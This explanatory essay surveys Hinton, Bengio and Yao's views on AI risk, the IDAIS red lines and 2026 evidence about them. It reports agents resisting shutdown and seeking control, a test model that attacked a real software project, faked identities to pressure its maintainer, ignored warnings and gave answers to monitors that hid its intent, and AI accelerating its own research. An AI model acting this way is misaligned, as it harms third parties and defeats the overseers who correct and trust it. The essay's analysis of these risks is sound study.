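Hinton left Google in 2023, aged 75, and timed his departure so he could warn the public about AI. He told Zhao (2025), in *Hinton Tells Me That Maternal Instincts Are Key to Preventing AI Takeover*, that people misusing AI was a more urgent danger than an AI takeover, but that people seemed to understand the takeover risk less well.

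Hinton's argument begins with the claim that language models understand what they read. Sceptics call them glorified autocomplete because they work by predicting the next word, but Hinton replies that predicting the first word of a good answer requires understanding the question. He adds that a model that learns a game only from lists of moves will in effect build its own picture of the board. If he is right, AI already has something like human understanding, and there is no obvious reason for it to stop at the human level.

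Hinton usually argues that digital networks also have an advantage over brains because many identical copies of a network can each learn from different data and then pool what they have learned directly, whereas people have to share knowledge slowly in words. At the end of 2025, he expected superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans, even sooner than he had before, because so much money and talent was going into the field. Some results still did not impress him, including a false answer from OpenAI's GPT-5 that Geoffrey Hinton had never won a Nobel Prize.

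At the Shanghai conference where Yao gave his interview, Hinton said that AI agents will want to survive and to achieve the goals people give them, and that they will seek more control because it helps with both. Bengio's reasoning is much the same, but Hinton puts more weight on what happens when somebody tries to switch the agents off. *'AI Godfather' Geoffrey Hinton Warns About AI Takeover Risks at WAIC* (Jin and Qian, 2025) reports him saying that a superintelligent agent would talk its operators out of it as easily as an adult manipulates a three-year-old. He compared humanity to someone raising a tiger cub, who must either get rid of it or train it not to attack. Hinton thinks that getting rid of AI is no longer possible.

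If Hinton is right, the Oxford plan to shut down every copy of a dangerous system has another weakness besides open-weight models, because it depends on people still choosing to shut it down. His objection applies to systems much more capable than the people in charge of them, so preparing to shut down weaker ones could still be worthwhile.

In December 2024 Hinton put the chance that AI would cause human extinction within three decades at 10 to 20 per cent. This estimate is best read as an expert's personal judgement, and it is now two years old. His warnings have not softened since. In September 2026 he said that AI "may derive subgoals that cause it to want to get rid of people", even if nobody uses it maliciously (Ma, 2026, *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*). Two months later he warned of an AI "Chernobyl" (Kennedy, 2026, *'Godfather' of artificial intelligence warns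 an AI 'Chernobyl' is coming*).

He has also said that at least a third of computing resources should go towards keeping AI aligned with human intentions. The early IDAIS statements called for a third of research budgets rather than of computing resources.

### A mother instead of a servant

Hinton's own solution is to build AI with "maternal instincts". zhangxinyue (2025) reported the idea in August 2025, a few weeks after the Shanghai dialogue, in *'Godfather of AI' Warns Superintelligence May Wipe Out Humanity Without "Maternal Instincts"*, and contrasted it with enforcing obedience. Hinton told Zhao that a baby controlling its mother is the only case he knows of in which a less intelligent being controls a more intelligent one. The baby has this control because evolution made mothers care. A mother can't bear to hear her baby cry, and her hormones reward her for looking after it.

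Hinton has an answer to the fear that a superintelligent system could rewrite its own code. He says most mothers would not switch off their maternal instincts even if they could, because they know their child would suffer, and an AI that truly cared about people would keep caring for the same reason. If one AI mother did go rogue, he thinks other AI mothers would have to restrain it, since human oversight would not be enough.

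This is hard to reconcile with the Shanghai Consensus, which Hinton had signed that July and which calls for AI systems to remain aligned with human values and under human control. An AI mother would be aligned but not under control in the usual sense, because the baby can't correct her or shut her down. Hinton accepts this, and told Zhao that "we are the babies, and the AI is the mother". He may see control as the right aim for present systems and care as the only hope for superintelligent ones, which would make the two positions compatible.

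The larger difficulty is that nobody knows how to give a machine such instincts, or how to check that it has them. A system that only pretended to care would behave like one that did while it was weak. Regulators who wanted proof would therefore face the problem of deception, which the Beijing signatories tried to address with a red line. Bengio's approach avoids this problem by trying to build a system with no wishes about the world.

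### What else they have signed

The three have signed several other joint texts, though Yao does not seem to have signed the best known of them at its launch. That text, the Center for AI Safety's 2023 *Statement on AI Risk*, is a single sentence that calls for making the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton and Bengio are the first two signatories listed. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic also signed, as did Zhang, Yao's colleague at Tsinghua. The *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* lists Hinton, Bengio and the cryptographer Martin Hellman as the statement's three Turing Award winners.

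Yao and Bengio both signed the *Statement on Biosecurity Risks* from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological dangers. The statement's warning about biological weapons is much the same as the one in the London declaration. Hinton is not among the signatories, but his absence is little evidence of his views, since most of the signatories besides Yao and Bengio are specialists in biology or security.

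In October 2026, Bengio and Hinton signed *An Open Letter on AI and Cybersecurity from the Scientific Community* (2026), which calls for a global oversight body. BNN Bloomberg's *More damaging AI hacking incidents to come unless changes are made* (2026) confirms both signatures. The letter followed disclosures by OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google that their models had hacked outside organisations. The 420 signatories accept that the incidents can be read as a failure of alignment or as careless security, and they want work on both. They first ask developers to keep models with strong hacking abilities disconnected from the internet by default. This request is more immediate than anything in the London declaration, which concentrates on what happens before and after a model's release.

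All three laureates signed the statement on superintelligence that the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, released in October 2025. The Asia Business Daily's *From AI Scholars to Far-Right Figures* also names Yao among the Chinese signatories.

| Text | Main request | Bengio | Yao | Hinton |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction-risk statement, 2023 | Make the risk of extinction a global priority | Signed | Not known to have signed | Signed |
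| "Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress", *Science*, 2024 | Prepare for extreme risks through research and regulation | Co-author | Co-author | Co-author |
| Global Call for AI Red Lines, 2025 | An international agreement on enforceable red lines | Signed | Signed | Signed |
| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | A conditional ban on developing superintelligence | Signed | Signed | Signed |
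| NTI statement on AI and biology | Safeguards for AI in the life sciences | Signed | Signed | Not listed |
| Letter on AI and cybersecurity, October 2026 | Containment, incident reports and an international standards body | Signed | Unclear | Signed |

The superintelligence statement goes further than anything from IDAIS. The Beijing red lines forbid particular abilities and actions, but the statement would forbid a whole level of capability until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably", as quoted in Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). Bengio can easily support that condition, because one use he and his colleagues foresee for Scientist AI is helping to build superintelligent systems more safely. The statement is much stronger than Yao's reported remarks in Shanghai, and his reasons for signing can't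 be inferred from his signature alone. Hinton's signature is the oddest of the three, because he had proposed an AI mother two months earlier, and it is doubtful whether a superintelligence that looked after people without obeying them would count as controllable.

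## Three disputes about the approach and the evidence on them

### Is the danger serious enough for red lines?

Some Turing laureates reject the alarm behind the dialogues. The best known are Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 award with Bengio and Hinton, and Richard Sutton, who won the 2024 award with Andrew Barto for their work on reinforcement learning. LeCun thinks today's AI is too limited to be very dangerous. Sutton expects AI to surpass humans and thinks people should welcome this.

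LeCun argues that a language model, which learns mostly from text, can't acquire a working picture of the physical world or plan well within it. If so, developers won't reach human-level intelligence by making these models bigger, and rules for superhuman systems are premature. He left Meta at the end of 2025 to start a company that takes a different approach, so he has a commercial interest in being right, although he held the view long before he started the company.

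LeCun also denies that intelligence brings a desire to dominate. When Hinton proposed AI with maternal instincts in August 2025, he answered that this was a simplified version of his own plan for "objective-driven" AI. Such a system could act only to complete the objectives people gave it, within guardrails built into its design.

LeCun also has a political objection. In November 2025, after Anthropic reported that hackers had used its model Claude to automate much of a spying campaign, LeCun complained that dubious studies were scaring people into regulating open-weight models out of existence. An accusation of self-interest doesn't fit the dialogues well, because SAIF takes no money from corporate AI labs. But he has a point about the effect of regulation, since a large company can afford to write a safety case more easily than a university can.

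In a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutton argued that nobody speaks for humanity as a whole, so nobody can decide on its behalf how AI should develop. He also argued that researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works and won't stop at the human level, and that the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power over time. He concludes that AI, or people enhanced by it, will inevitably succeed humanity as it is now, and that people could be as proud of their successors as parents are of their children. His first premise implies that IDAIS will fail, because the dialogues exist to get governments to agree. Barto is more cautious, and said after winning the award that releasing software to millions of people without safeguards was bad engineering.

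The signatories can reply to LeCun with evidence. Bengio told Transformer in February 2026 that several concerns had been "only theoretical until this year". Five months later the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, gave AI agents a hacking exercise on a simulated network. It left them connected to the internet and switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations in 10 of the 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19. In the worst case it submitted malicious code to a public software project and created fake identities to pressure its maintainer into accepting the code. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

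Nobody had told the model to deceive anyone. AISI concluded that the deception was a by-product of trying to finish a difficult exercise. That conclusion is much closer to Bengio's account of the danger than to LeCun's, because a system with no desire to dominate people may still deceive them if doing so helps it complete its task.

LeCun could fairly answer that this is a fault of language models, and that guardrails built into a system would hold better than written instructions. Later experiments partly support this. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the incident in a simulation and edited the model's notes to make it clearer that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. Even after 16 such edits, Mythos 5 continued the attack every time. When they also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it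 still attacked in 3 of 25 attempts.

It is harder to tell whether the problem is getting better. The same researchers ran eight models through 100 other simulated scenarios. Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code in 60% of runs, its later Mythos 5.1 in 0.3%, and its Opus 5.5 in none. This looks like a fault that engineers found and fixed, as LeCun would expect. However, the newer Anthropic models were also much more likely to suspect that somebody was testing their alignment, so they may behave worse when they don't suspect it. Among OpenAI's models, the rate rose from 0% for GPT-5.5 to 7% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 32% for GPT-6 Astra. Astra usually reasoned that the results it received were fake, so its figure is also hard to interpret.

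Tests that models can't distinguish from real work would do a lot to settle the argument with LeCun, but not the one with Sutton. Sutton mostly agrees with Hinton about where AI is heading, and both envision AI in charge. Hinton wants to be sure first that it will care about people as a mother cares about her child. Sutton is less worried about what happens to humanity in its present form, and no experiment can show whether he should worry more.

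### Can anyone test the red lines, and has AI crossed one?

Shanghai AI Lab, a Chinese laboratory, has made the most systematic attempt to test models against red lines. Its *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) covers cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, persuasion, uncontrolled AI research, deception, self-replication and collusion. The laboratory calls its early-warning thresholds yellow lines, and sorts models into green, yellow and red zones. A developer can release a model in the green zone and keep monitoring it. A model in the yellow zone needs stronger safeguards and a controlled release. If a model is in the red zone, the developer should stop its development, its release or both.

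Concordia AI reports that the evaluation covered 18 models, all of which fell in the green or yellow zones. None reached the yellow line for cyberattacks or uncontrolled research. Most were in the yellow zone for persuasion, and the laboratory could not rule out yellow-zone biological and chemical risks.

These results show that testing is possible, but they are weak evidence about the Beijing red lines. The laboratory chose its own thresholds and published the results in July 2025, a year before the AISI incident, and the 2026 evidence is less reassuring.

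The Beijing red line on cyberattacks concerns what a system is able to do. Mythos 5 acted on its own, but its attack failed, so the incident doesn't establish whether it could have done serious damage. AISI thought that in several cases success had been close and human vigilance had prevented it.

The case is stronger that Mythos 5 crossed the power-seeking line, which covers actions whether or not they cause damage. Inventing people to pressure a stranger looks like an undue attempt to gain influence. One agent also left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind. But all this served a hacking exercise, and the Beijing signatories probably had something more ambitious in mind. They never defined "unduly", so no one can say for certain whether Mythos 5 crossed the line.

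The deception line is also close. When researchers asked directly, Mythos 5 often answered that the attack would harm a real person, but it attacked anyway when they let it resume the task. Järviniemi and colleagues found this in six of the seven models they tested in the recreated incident. A regulator who relied on such answers would badly misjudge the models. Mythos 5 also gave bad reasons for treating its target as part of the exercise. For example, it inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers use such assistants. Reasoning like this can make an attack look legitimate to an automated monitor. But the researchers discovered the pattern, partly by reading the model's reasoning, so saying that the model could "consistently" mislead them would be an exaggeration.

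The most worrying evidence on weapons comes from the signatories themselves. The London text, as Tsinghua AIR reproduces it, refers to controlled studies in which AI gave "substantial virology uplift" in writing laboratory protocols, compared with internet access alone. Writing virology protocols is not the same as designing weapons, but it is uncomfortably close to the help that the Beijing red line forbids. The London signatories didn't mention that this might involve a red line.

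The hardest line to apply is the one on self-improvement. Between August and October 2026, METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI, studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. It reviewed internal data on models, computing power and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR found that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance. The estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and drops to 1.4 times when the analysis includes models from other companies.

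A doubling implies that AI speeds up the researchers themselves by much more. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, makes a rough calculation:

1. A model's capabilities depend on computing power and on how efficiently its algorithms use that power. If only the algorithms are improving faster, they must improve two to three times as fast for overall progress to double.
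2. Better algorithms come from researchers' labour and from experiments, which need computing power. If the two matter equally, labour has to grow by the square of the speed-up, so by four to nine times.
3. Researchers find the easy improvements first, so keeping up the faster pace takes still more labour. Cotra's guess is about ten times.

Anthropic staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve times. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, considers the figure very uncertain.

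On the natural reading, this doesn't breach a line that forbids AI to improve itself "without explicit human approval and assistance", because Anthropic's researchers still approve the work and take part in it. But the red line covers what a system is able to do, so their supervision isn't decisive, as they might be supervising a system that could improve itself without them. The word "and" is also ambiguous. If a system crosses the line only when it needs neither approval nor assistance, a company could automate all of its research and comply by having somebody sign off the result. If doing without just one of them is enough to cross the line, the same company would be in breach. The second reading seems closer to the purpose of the rule, since a person who can't follow the research can't meaningfully approve it.

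An experiment could in principle settle whether a model has crossed this line, but testers would have to let the model try to build a better one alone, which is what they fear. Early-warning thresholds look more useful. Anthropic's threshold for AI-driven research applies when progress reaches, or the company expects it to reach, twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with the company that catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold. On 10 November Anthropic wrote in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold for accelerated progress because of what it expected from future models.

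There may not be much time to act on the warning. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027. RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, where each AI system builds a better one. Extrapolations like this assume that nothing will slow progress, though METR found no obvious bottleneck.

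The 2026 evidence is also relevant to the London signatories' forecast that non-state actors with few resources would gain some state-level hacking abilities by about April 2027. In June 2026 the heads of the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, jointly called for action. Their warning shows that official opinion has moved toward the signatories' concern, but it doesn't confirm the forecast.

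Measurements of open-weight models are more informative because criminals can run these models without anyone's permission. AISI found that two recent Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were about as good at cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. If the gap stays this small, an open model should match the closed models of April 2026 well before the forecast period ends. The part of the forecast about access therefore looks likely to come true, at least if "certain state-level" capabilities is read generously.

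The signatories also thought significant damage was likely within the year, but the evidence for this is thinner. The AISI incident caused no known harm. Neither that incident nor the ones that AI companies disclosed later in the year involved criminals, since the agents belonged to the testers and developers. If anything, these cases show a gap in the London text, which mostly covers misuse of AI by outsiders and has little on accidents inside the institutions that build and test it.

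### Will rival states cooperate?

In a speech in Shanghai in July 2025, Hinton divided the risks of AI by whether countries' interests coincide. He doesn't expect governments to cooperate on preventing cyberattacks or fake videos, because they use both against each other. But no government wants AI to take over, and one that found out how to prevent it would gladly tell the others. He pointed out that the United States and the Soviet Union cooperated to avoid nuclear war even at the height of the Cold War. He proposed a network of national institutes to study how to make AI benevolent. He thinks they could share what they learned without revealing how to make AI more intelligent, because the two problems are largely separate.

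Nine months later the London signatories asked for cooperation on cyberattacks, where Hinton expects it to fail, though they limited the request to attacks by non-state actors. The United States and China both lose when a gang shuts down a hospital, so their interests overlap more than Hinton's division suggests. But governments sometimes tolerate or use criminal hackers who attack their rivals. A state that reports a software flaw to a rival may also be giving away a weapon, because the flaw is valuable to whoever hears of it first.

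Some of the London requests need less trust than others. The signatories wanted each leading country to build its own capacity to test models for dangerous abilities, which doesn't require either side to reveal anything. Screening DNA orders is similar, since neither country gives up much by stopping terrorists from buying a pathogen. Sharing threat data and software flaws across borders will probably be the hardest part, for the reason Hinton gave.

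His hope for cooperation against an AI takeover assumes that countries can share safety knowledge without also sharing knowledge of how to build stronger AI, which isn't always possible. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because it could help other developers move faster. A foreign inspector checking for uncontrolled self-improvement would want much the same evidence, and a government is unlikely to give a rival power information that a company withholds from its competitors.

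Bengio has looked for a way round this problem. In 2025 he co-wrote a paper with Ben Bucknall, Conor McGurk of SAIF and others on which kinds of safety research geopolitical rivals could safely share. They thought verification methods and common protocols were promising, because these can help both sides without giving either much of an advantage. Their proposal is narrower than Hinton's and easier to start on. Yao is not known to have published a comparable argument, but he signed the London text, which gives the United States and China "a particular responsibility for coordination". He and Bengio both sit on the steering committee of the *Singapore Consensus 2026*, alongside the head of Shanghai AI Laboratory and Chris Meserole of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Scientists from rival countries can evidently work together, but it is much less clear that their governments will.

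The laureates have had access to people in power, both at the dialogues and outside them. In July 2025 Hinton and Yao met Chen Jining, the Communist Party secretary of Shanghai and one of the 24 members of the Politburo. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Craig Mundie, an adviser to Microsoft, also attended. Hinton also met Long Teng, a vice minister of science and technology, and told him that AI must remain under human control. Concordia AI notes that the official accounts of both meetings omit the specific safety risks they discussed.

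Chinese policy has since taken up some similar themes, but IDAIS should not be credited with all of this. At the conference after the Shanghai dialogue, China proposed a global AI cooperation organisation, and the organisers released an action plan that included emergency responses, shared threat information and safety tests that countries would accept from one another. Concordia AI could not identify a government body responsible for carrying out the plan. Chinese companies also signed updated voluntary safety commitments, which mention risks in "frontier fields" without defining them. The United States and China held talks in September 2026. IDAIS participants had wanted more cooperation, but that is not evidence that they caused the talks.

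The best candidate for direct influence is in the research community. *Towards AI-45° Law* (2024), which sets out the thinking behind the Shanghai evaluation, proposes only basic testing for models below an early-warning threshold and stricter checks above it. The Venice rule, from three months earlier, is worded almost identically. Even here the influence may have run both ways, since Zhou Bowen, the laboratory's director, had publicly suggested yellow and red lines that July, after the Beijing meeting but before the Venice one.

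Critics can reasonably complain that five rounds of agreement have produced little action. The scientists have asked for registration, independent audits and binding limits since 2023 or 2024, and no international body enforces any of their red lines. The London signatories more or less concede this when they write that "preparation has lagged" and that current safeguards are "far from adequate". In their defence, scientists can't pass laws, and private contacts may take years to affect policy. But this argument would be more convincing if the organisers published a record of which requests each government had accepted, refused or ignored.
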